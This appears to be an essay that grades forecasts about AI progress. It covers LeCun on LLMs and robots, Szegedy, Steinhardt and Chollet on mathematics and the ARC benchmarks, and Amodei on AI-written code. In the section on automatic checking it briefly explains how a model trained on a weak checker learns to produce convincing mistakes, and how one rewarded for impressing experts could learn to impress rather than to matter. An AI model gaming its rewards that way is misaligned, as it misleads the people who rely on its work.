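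Some evidence favours V-JEPA. Researchers showed it possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured how far each video departed from its predictions. According to The Decoder, it did well on three such tests, and 128 hours of training video were enough for it to learn some basic physics. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and another multimodal LLM did little better than chance. A model that predicted pixels also did poorly, as LeCun would expect. But those were models from 2024, and the LLMs had to judge the videos in words, while the researchers measured V-JEPA's prediction errors directly.

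Other companies have continued to develop systems that generate video anyway. PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* describes Cosmos, a system that developers use to generate training data for robots and self-driving cars. In August 2025 Google DeepMind showed Genie 3, which generates a scene that a user can move through and change. After each action, it predicts the next view by generating pixels, which is close to what LeCun had called doomed. It is not yet known whether robots will learn more from such systems than from JEPA.

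LeCun sometimes ignores his own distinction between generating video and planning. In Davos in January 2025, he said that training a system to predict what happens next in a video was "a completely intractable task". By then, several companies were selling models that could continue a clip convincingly. He would have been more accurate to say that nobody had shown these models could plan.

### Five years for LLMs

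In the same Davos session, a questioner asked whether anyone had a clear idea of where AI would be in five years. According to the World Economic Forum's official transcript, *Debating Technology*, LeCun replied that the shelf life of LLMs was "fairly short, probably three to five years", and that "within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The transcript continues, "It is not as kind of the central component of any AI system", but "It is not" is presumably a mistranscription of "at least not".

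The prediction is therefore not due until January 2030. It concerns LLMs only as the central component, and LeCun expects them to remain in use in a smaller role. In the design he described to Fridman, a system would first search for a good answer among abstract representations. A simple autoregressive model would then put the answer into words.

Nearly two of the five years have passed, and the industry has moved the other way. LLMs are at the centre of the leading chatbots and of the agents that now write software and do research. For LeCun to be right, the industry would have to reverse quickly. He recalled in his conversation with Manyika that speech recognition had done so: within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved it, practically every speech recogniser on a phone used a neural network. But speech recognition was a small business then compared with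 LLMs today, and the new method had already beaten the old one, whereas no rival has yet beaten LLMs at the work people buy them for.

Someone grading the prediction in 2030 may find "LLM" harder to interpret than "central component". Today's reasoning models do much more than continue a text, and multimodal ones take in pictures and sound. LeCun told Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". If he applied that distinction widely, he could already claim that his prediction had come true.

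His other statements don't support such a reading. At Davos, four months after OpenAI released o1, LeCun described attempts to "bolt some warts" on LLMs to give them a little reasoning and planning, which implies that the results are still LLMs. In 2024 he had told Fridman that LLMs with added vision were "basically hacks", but he still called them LLMs. At a talk in April 2026, reported by Brown University (2026), he complained that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence. That complaint would make little sense if he thought the industry had stopped using LLMs. Today's reasoning and multimodal models therefore count as LLMs, at least when their core is a network that learned mainly by predicting text and still produces its output token by token.

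"Nobody in their right mind" isn't a usable threshold, since LeCun could say that it excludes anyone who still uses LLMs. A fairer test would be to check what kind of network chooses the next step in each of the ten most widely used AI assistants and agents in January 2030. LeCun was right if it is an LLM in none of them, or perhaps one, and wrong if it is an LLM in most of them. This may be hard to establish where companies keep their designs secret, though anyone can inspect the open-weight models.

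### Dishwashers, cats and AMI Labs

LeCun's case is strongest where a machine has to handle physical objects. He often cites roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox that chess and integrals are easy for computers, while things people do without thinking are hard. He told Fridman that LLMs can pass the bar exam but can't learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can learn in one go. Driverless taxis have weakened his other standard example, the teenager learning to drive, though the taxis needed far more practice than a teenager does.

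He also compares LLMs with cats. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes an Observer article in which he said that a house cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in all. The largest LLMs had about as many parameters (adjustable weights), yet the cat understood the physical world far better. Connections and parameters are only loosely comparable, so the similar totals add little to his argument. He was right about the cat's better understanding, and at Davos he could still say that no robot did what a cat can do.

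By 2026 LeCun was using stronger language, even though the evidence for his claims had weakened. In April he called AI "completely helpless" in the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris that summer, he said LLMs were "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He pointed out that there were still no domestic robots.

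"Completely useless" is no longer true. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

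Neither result comes close to showing that a robot could clear an unfamiliar dinner table. One comes from a simulation, and the other from a factory, where the parts and the task are known in advance. The argument about compounding errors is also stronger for robots than for text, because a robot cannot undo many of its mistakes, such as dropping a wine glass. If a household chore had five steps, each as hard as the average task in the simulation, the best model would complete it about 8% of the time. A robot that handled each item correctly 96% of the time would load 30 dishes without a mistake only 29% of the time.

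LeCun therefore deserves credit for saying, when LLMs were passing professional exams, that household robots would take much longer. His forecast for them is fairly optimistic. PYMNTS reported that he said, while still at Meta, that robotics could have its "ChatGPT moment" in three to five years if world models arrived. At Davos he said that the coming decade might be the decade of robotics. He did not specify in either remark what a robot would have to do.

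LeCun left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, and is its executive chairman. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that he and his colleagues preferred "advanced machine intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" because they consider human intelligence quite specialised. The company gives him a financial interest in the failure of LLMs, but it can't be the reason for his views, because he was saying much the same at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs of its own.

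## Szegedy, Steinhardt and Chollet on mathematics and reasoning tests, 2019 to 2026

LeCun concedes that AI can check its own work when the work is a mathematical proof, and Christian Szegedy based a forecast on that fact. Szegedy was known for his work on image-recognition networks and had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network so that it trains much faster. In 2019 he predicted that within ten years computers would be at least as good at solving problems as the world's top mathematicians. In 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026, according to Jordan News' *AI is coming for mathematics, too*. He kept to that date in an early 2026 interview for Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, saying he expected "superhuman intelligence" in mathematics, meaning the ability to solve problems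 that people can't, by the end of the year.

Jacob Steinhardt and François Chollet, whose forecasts the table also covers, both expected less of AI than it delivered.

| Forecast | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy, 2019: a computer will match the best mathematicians at solving problems | 2029 | Met, about three years early |
| Szegedy, 2022: the same | 2026 | Met |
| Steinhardt, 2021: the best score on the MATH benchmark will probably still be below 50% | June 2025 | Missed. It passed 50% in June 2022 |
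| Chollet, 2017: no deep learning model will turn a product description into the right code | Never | Missed |
| Chollet, 2024: OpenAI's o3 may score under 30% on the next ARC test | 2025 | Met, by the version of o3 that OpenAI released |

### Szegedy's plan: teach a machine to read mathematics

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in, but a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, accepts no gaps. The best known is Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). To prove in Lean that two odd numbers add up to an even one, a user has to specify that the numbers are whole, define "odd" as one more than twice a whole number, and justify every rearrangement that turns (2*j* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) into 2(*j* + *k* + 1). Lean then confirms that each step follows from the ones before,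 or rejects the proof.

Translating mathematics into formal language by hand is slow, so by 2019 people had translated only a small part of it. Szegedy wanted a neural network to do this automatically, which researchers call autoformalisation. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, he argued that the ordinary literature contains far more mathematics than any formal library, and that a machine able to read it would have enough material to become a strong reasoner.

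His plan was to train two programs in a loop. The first, a neural network, reads a passage and estimates, as a list of numbers, roughly what its formal version should look like. The second searches for formal statements close to that estimate and tries to prove them. Successful translations and proofs become training examples for both, and the improved system moves on to harder passages in the literature. *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI* (2021) summarises the method and notes that the search was still a difficult part.

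Working from human papers would keep the program near theorems that interest people. A program that invented its own theorems for practice, much as game-playing programs improve by playing themselves, could end up working on any of the infinitely many true statements that nobody cares about. Szegedy also expected the skill to carry over to other subjects. *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023) quotes his claim that success "would represent a breakthrough for general AI".

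The translation is the weak point, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind. Suppose a careless translation is about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is technically true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years promoting Lean, raised this worry about AI-written code in the same Science News article.

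Autoformalisation nevertheless arrived sooner than Josef Urban, one of its pioneers, had expected. When he began working on it in 2014, he thought it would take 25 years. His paper *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes how general coding agents wrote those lines. In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its program Gauss had taken three weeks to finish formalising the strong prime number theorem, on which Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had spent 18 months. Szegedy now works for Math, Inc., so he has a stake in his forecast. Gauss has since formalised two of Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres, though Scientific American describes mathematicians' response as muted.

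### Steinhardt's forecasters and the MATH benchmark

Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, helped to create two of the most widely used benchmarks of the early 2020s. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the solver has to write the answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. When MATH came out in 2021, the best model got about 7% right, while a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40%. Steinhardt and his co-authors warned that scores were rising very slowly with model size, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models.

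That summer Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of these tested the recognition of images that someone has tampered with and of actions in short videos. Forecasters gave a range of scores with probabilities, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their best guess.

The forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by 2025, which astonished Steinhardt. He wrote in August 2021 that he wasn't sure his own range would have extended to 50%, but he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong. He and the forecasters were both far too cautious. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It scored 50.3% on MATH, within two points of the 2025 forecast, three years early.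 The best MMLU score was 68%, against a forecast of 57%.

*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's later review, puts both results in the far right tail of what the forecasters had thought possible. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. A forecaster who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* had written at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread). The forecaster thought a wider range might have fixed the MMLU forecast, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

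Another commenter offers a better explanation. In mid-2021 the only published MATH results came from models that gave an answer more or less directly. Researchers then found that models do much better if they write out their working, and better still if they try each problem many times and submit the most common answer. This voting raised Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3%, and it works because right answers agree while wrong ones tend to differ from each other. The MATH paper's warning that progress would need new methods was accurate, but anyone who took it to mean slow progress was wrong, because the methods were simple and arrived in about a year.

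In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for both benchmarks. When he scored them a year later, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had done best, Steinhardt was slightly behind, and the Hypermind forecasters had done worst. AI experts who had entered a formal tournament also did fairly well. This surprised him, because the experts he had talked to in 2021 and 2022 had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. He suspected that people are more careful when giving numbers in a competition than in casual conversation. If he is right, that is a reason to expect little accuracy from predictions researchers make on stage.

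Steinhardt discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the episode in a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* The episode supports only limited conclusions because just two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, produced a big surprise. Progress on the image and video benchmarks was much closer to the forecasts. But progress on MATH never slowed enough to match them. The forecasters had expected 52% by June 2025, and by then the best models were getting nearly all of it right.

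### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet wrote Keras, a widely used neural network library, and was for years one of the best-informed sceptics of what such networks could do. In a 2017 post on the limitations of deep learning, he wrote that programming, long-term planning and scientific reasoning were out of reach for these models, "no matter how much data you throw at them". For example, he said nobody could train a model to read a new product description and write the code, even with millions of descriptions and the code engineers had written for each.

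AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, often from instructions much vaguer than a product description, so Chollet's claim has failed. He could reply that today's systems, unlike the models of 2017, also run their code and correct it, but deep learning models do both the writing and the correcting.

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test whether a model can work out a rule it hasn't seen before, an ability he thought other benchmarks failed to measure. A good score on MMLU, by contrast, may reflect how much a model has read. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which the second grid results from applying some rule to the first, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow. The solver then has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy.

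LLMs did very poorly on ARC. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, while programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached as much as 50% years before. Chollet concluded that an LLM is a store of small programs learned from human text. In his view, it answers a question by fetching and running the program that fits best, so it can do very well on familiar tasks and fail at new ones. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on ARC's private test rose from 33% to 55.5% in a 2024 contest, but the benchmark remained unbeaten.

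Two weeks after that report, OpenAI's o3 beat it. Chollet's analysis, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives the details of two runs on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

A person would do a puzzle for about $5. In both runs, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, or perhaps 40,000 words of working on a few coloured grids. The more expensive run cost more because it made more attempts. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and didn't provide a version without that training for comparison.

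Chollet changed his mind quickly and in public. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also argued that it confirmed part of his earlier view, because no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to such a score. That argument is fair, since making models bigger had raised scores by five percentage points in four years.

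His description of o3 is more debatable. He speculated that it searched through possible lines of reasoning, probably with another model to judge them, and that it had thereby fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". OpenAI's researchers described o3 as an LLM trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer. If they are right, the limitation came from how developers had trained LLMs until then, rather than from LLMs as such. LeCun's remark about systems that are "no longer pure LLMs" raises the same difficulty, because a prediction about what LLMs can't do can never be proved wrong if each model that succeeds is no longer counted as an LLM.

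Chollet did make a new, testable forecast. He wrote that the next version, ARC-AGI-2, might bring o3's score below 30% even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, not the one he had tested, scored about 3%. People who tried the puzzles averaged about 60%, though each puzzle was solved by at least two of them. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already reached 84.6%.

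ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with simple video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. The leading models scored under 1% at launch. Nine months later, that figure is weak evidence of what models can do now, because scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to 85% in ten months.

Chollet had denied throughout 2024 that passing ARC would amount to human-level AI, so releasing new versions was consistent with his earlier position. Knoop and Chollet (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation*, describe the aim as shrinking the gap between what is easy for people and what is easy for AI to zero. Chollet would consider AI human-level once nobody can think of a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This test has no deadline, but anyone can refute a claim to have passed it by producing such a task.

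### From Olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems earned 28 points, enough for silver. According to Live Science, people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days, while students get four and a half hours per session. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, within the time limit and in ordinary English. OpenAI announced the same score for its own system. Neither system solved the sixth problem. In 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, several systems got full marks.

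The mathematician Ravi Vakil was pleased by the gold medal but told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that it did not represent "superhuman intelligence". He was right, since dozens of teenagers had done just as well. Olympiad problems also have known solutions that fit on a few pages.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is closer to research. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems that would take specialists days or weeks, each with an answer that a computer can check. The best model got about 5% when Epoch introduced the level in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). However, the problems require answers rather than proofs, and every answer is already known.

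By then AI was settling questions that nobody had been able to answer. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to a point in the same space. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. Anyone can check this by calculation. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that someone had verified the counterexample in Lean by the next morning.

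In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the equations for fluid flow break down. In *Transformation*, Kakaes describes a dispute over credit that arose because the agents had drawn on a long research programme by human mathematicians.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

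The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. By the next day independent mathematicians had run the proof through several proof checkers.

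Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden, 2026, *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). But he had guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and then moving to one where two ideas might work together, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

On 2 December Anthropic followed with a much shorter proof, in a five-page paper signed by Claude. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many directions) maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) in Matemáticas y sus fronteras,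 an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

### Whether this is a superhuman mathematician

Szegedy's forecast was about solving problems, and by that measure it came true weeks before its deadline. No mathematician has ever settled as many open questions in as many fields in half a year as AI did. Human guidance doesn't account for these results. Alpöge got the idea of trying the Jacobian conjecture from a colleague, but *The month AI conquered math* describes Fable as working alone, and OpenAI used one prompt each for most of its October problems.

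A better objection is that AI may have solved famous problems that happened to suit it while failing at thousands that people would find easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him pointing out that people had for decades named it in advance as the result to watch for. He adds that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

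A grader could still set a higher standard, such as Jacob Hilton's definition of "vastly superhuman" mathematical AI in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Such a system takes a problem and returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. Nobody has shown that any system can do this. The October model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems, and a person could surely solve some of those in ten years. But Hilton's standard is much higher than Szegedy's, since no human mathematician could meet it either.

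Other researchers were more cautious than Szegedy. In May 2026 Castelvecchi (2026) quoted Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, who hoped that "perhaps by 2030" AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Hinton's prediction that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. AI surpassed them at solving problems about five months later. Buzzard said in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because models fill gaps with plausible padding. That was no longer true by November, because Lean, his favourite proof-checking tool, rejects padding.

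Buzzard's other doubt, about whether machines can ask good questions, has held up better. He told Roytburg that they are "abysmal" at it, and that their questions are all boring, obviously true or obviously false. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University made a similar point in Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*. She said that deciding what is worth proving is as important as proving it, and that she had seen no AI come up with problems or "new mathematical universes to explore". People posed every famous problem that AI solved in 2026. A fair test would mix AI's questions with those of leading mathematicians, hide who wrote each one, and see which ones specialists choose to work on.

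Whether AI can build theories is harder to judge, partly because the Riemann proof is so hard to read. Mathematicians value a great proof for introducing ideas that others can use elsewhere. Claude's 17-million-line proof may contain such ideas, but nobody yet knows. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At ten minutes a page, reading it would take about 20 years of working days. Shorter proofs offer some evidence of originality. Castelvecchi reports that mathematicians saw surprising connections between fields in a model's solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems.

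The grade therefore depends on which version of Szegedy's forecast one uses. His forecast about problem-solving has come true. His forecast about "finding and proving" theorems by 2030 is still open if "finding" means choosing what deserves a proof, and so is his claim that machines would surpass people in general reasoning. Szegedy seems content for machines to solve the problems while people choose the direction. He told Science News that problem-solving by humans "will basically vanish" from mathematics, and that people would steer AI towards the areas they care about.

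### Why tasks with automatic checking moved fastest

Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, gave much of the explanation in *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023). He wrote that a proof checker gives machine learning "a clear signal as to whether the result is successful". That signal helps both when a model is looking for a proof and when developers train it.

Suppose that a model has a chance *p* of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Over *k* attempts, its chance of at least one success is

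$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With one chance in 1,000 per attempt, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly (99.3%) include a correct proof. But someone has to pick it out from thousands of wrong ones. If a referee always recognises a correct proof but also accepts a fraction *q* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If a human referee accepts 1% of incorrect proofs and *p* is one in 1,000, only 9% of the proofs the referee accepts will be correct. With Lean, *q* is practically zero as long as the formal statement is faithful, so nearly every accepted proof is correct, however rarely the model succeeds. Lean can also check 5,000 attempts, which would exhaust any human referee.

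The same arithmetic applies to training. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that pass the check, so if most of those are wrong, the model learns to write convincing mistakes.

Formal proof is only one kind of automatic check. Google's AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for mathematical objects, such as efficient arrangements of shapes, and a computer scores each object. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial on 67 problems, in which AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 and equalled it for 36. Programs can also mark answers to MATH, FrontierMath and ARC, and can check most code by running tests on it.

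Szegedy was right about the value of checking, but AI only partly developed as he expected. He thought translating mathematics into formal language would teach machines to reason. The models that won gold in 2025 had learned to reason mainly in ordinary language, so less exact feedback can evidently also improve a model's reasoning a great deal. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check.

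A model learning to choose questions gets no such feedback. Mathematicians may take decades to find out whether a question was a good one, which is too long for a training run. Developers could reward a model for questions that experts like, but it might then learn what impresses experts at first, because that is easier to learn than what will turn out to matter.

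## Amodei on code and office jobs, 2025 and 2026

Computers can check code automatically, as they can formal proofs, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing nearly all code by March 2026. He was a researcher before he became an executive. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he describes working on speech recognition with Ng at Baidu, then spending a year at Google and several years leading research at OpenAI. There he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. He now runs Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude to programmers among others, so his forecasts about code are partly about his own product, as Ng's were about Baidu's cars.

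| Forecast | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed worldwide. Met late at Anthropic, on a loose count |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due |
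| Amodei, January 2026: AI might do most or all of what software engineers do | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Cannot be graded, though OpenAI says it met the goal |

### Whose code?

On 10 March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, whose president asked him how AI would affect jobs. He replied that a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, according to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He gave no probability for either forecast. (He had just put his confidence at 70 or 80%, but that was for a much broader forecast about AI as capable as Nobel laureates.)

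People who quote the forecast often omit Amodei's qualification that a programmer would still have to specify what the app should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether it was secure. AI would make programmers more productive while they still had to do those things. But he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", though he didn't say when.

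He also didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about employment in general, so most listeners would have assumed he meant everyone's. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took him to mean Anthropic's code, which it called a charitable interpretation. He could also have meant the code at all the leading AI companies.

| Whose code | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
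|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Met late, if scripts and experiments count | Missed |
| The leading AI companies' | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| The world's | Missed | Missed |

Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. News outlets reported that Amodei said AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research thought the reports summarized his words fairly but that the claim was false for Anthropic as a whole.

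Anthropic later published its own count. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only production code. The 80% may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line, and other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

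On the looser count, Anthropic probably passed 90% some time between October 2025 and May 2026, one to eight months late. "Essentially all" is hard to reconcile with "more than 80%". In August 2026 Anthropic still described Claude's share of merged code as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

For the other leading companies, the best-known evidence is what individual engineers say about themselves. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Engineers at OpenAI said much the same. But people who build coding agents are likely to be their keenest users. AI was already writing all of Cherny's code in January, but four months later its share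 across Anthropic was only somewhere above 80%.

### Measurements of the world's code

Nobody can count all the world's code, because companies keep most of it private. The available measurements count different things:

- DX, a company that studies software teams, asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI wrote.
- Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers by ShiftMag, a magazine for programmers.
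- GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) is an annual report from the site that hosts much of the world's software. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives its figures for pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that began with an AI agent's draft.
- Amplifying (2026) looked for the marks that agents leave in a sample of 1,990 public pull requests.
- *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for declared AI involvement in the commits (saved changes) to 5,682 projects that a great deal of other software depends on.

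| Period | What AI wrote or began | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter before November 2025 | Production code | 22% | ShiftMag, cited by Lenz |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Production code | 26.9% | ShiftMag, cited by Lenz |
| January to March 2026 | Merged code, by developers' own estimates | About 30% | DX |
| March 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub | 17% | GitHub |
| July 2026 | Commits to critical packages, if declared | 5.32% | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |
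| September 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub | Over 40% | GitHub |
| 1 December 2026 | Public pull requests with an agent's mark | 17.8% | Amplifying |

None of these was close to 90% at either deadline. When the first deadline passed, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. ShiftMag's 22% falls within that range, though Claude's estimate was a summary of surveys, not a measurement.

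The figures for declared AI are minimums, because a developer can paste in AI's code without mentioning it. They also vary with the projects and kinds of declaration counted. For the first half of 2026, an analyst at RedMonk found that under 1% of commits to fifteen large projects declared AI involvement. The study of critical packages found 4.13% over the same six months, but it covered far more projects and counted four kinds of declaration instead of two. GitHub's figure could be too high, since a person may rewrite most of an agent's draft.

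The growth is more impressive than the levels. The declared share in critical packages rose elevenfold in a year, from 0.48% in August 2025. GitHub's share rose by about 23 percentage points in six months, and would pass 90% in late 2027 if it kept rising at that rate. By that measure, Amodei would have been about two years too early. (A straight line is only a rough guide, because the last projects to adopt agents may be the most cautious ones.)

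### Why 90% of the lines is much less than 90% of the work

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. The other 24 go on deciding what to build, testing, finding faults, reviewing colleagues' code and meetings. AI then takes over 90% of the lines. They are mostly the easy ones, which used to take 10 of the 16 hours, and the engineer now needs 4 hours to check and correct them. That saves 6 hours, or 15% of the week, so the engineer can get about 18% more done. (All these numbers are invented.)

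Even if AI wrote every line instantly and perfectly, the other 24 hours of work would remain. When AI makes a fraction *f* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here *f* is 0.4, so *S* stays below 1.67 however large *s* becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Anthropic says it has encountered the law in its own work, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

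Redwood Research similarly guessed that Anthropic's engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value. A company that sells a coding tool also has reasons to use it even where it helps little, such as learning its weaknesses.

The 40-hour example assumes that the engineer writes no more code than before, but people write more code when it takes less effort. In Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026), John Gruber argues that AI is producing apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, and that people may be writing about as many lines as before. GitHub's counts support his argument, since they imply that about 90 million pull requests in March 2026 did not start with an agent's draft, and as many as 165 million in September.

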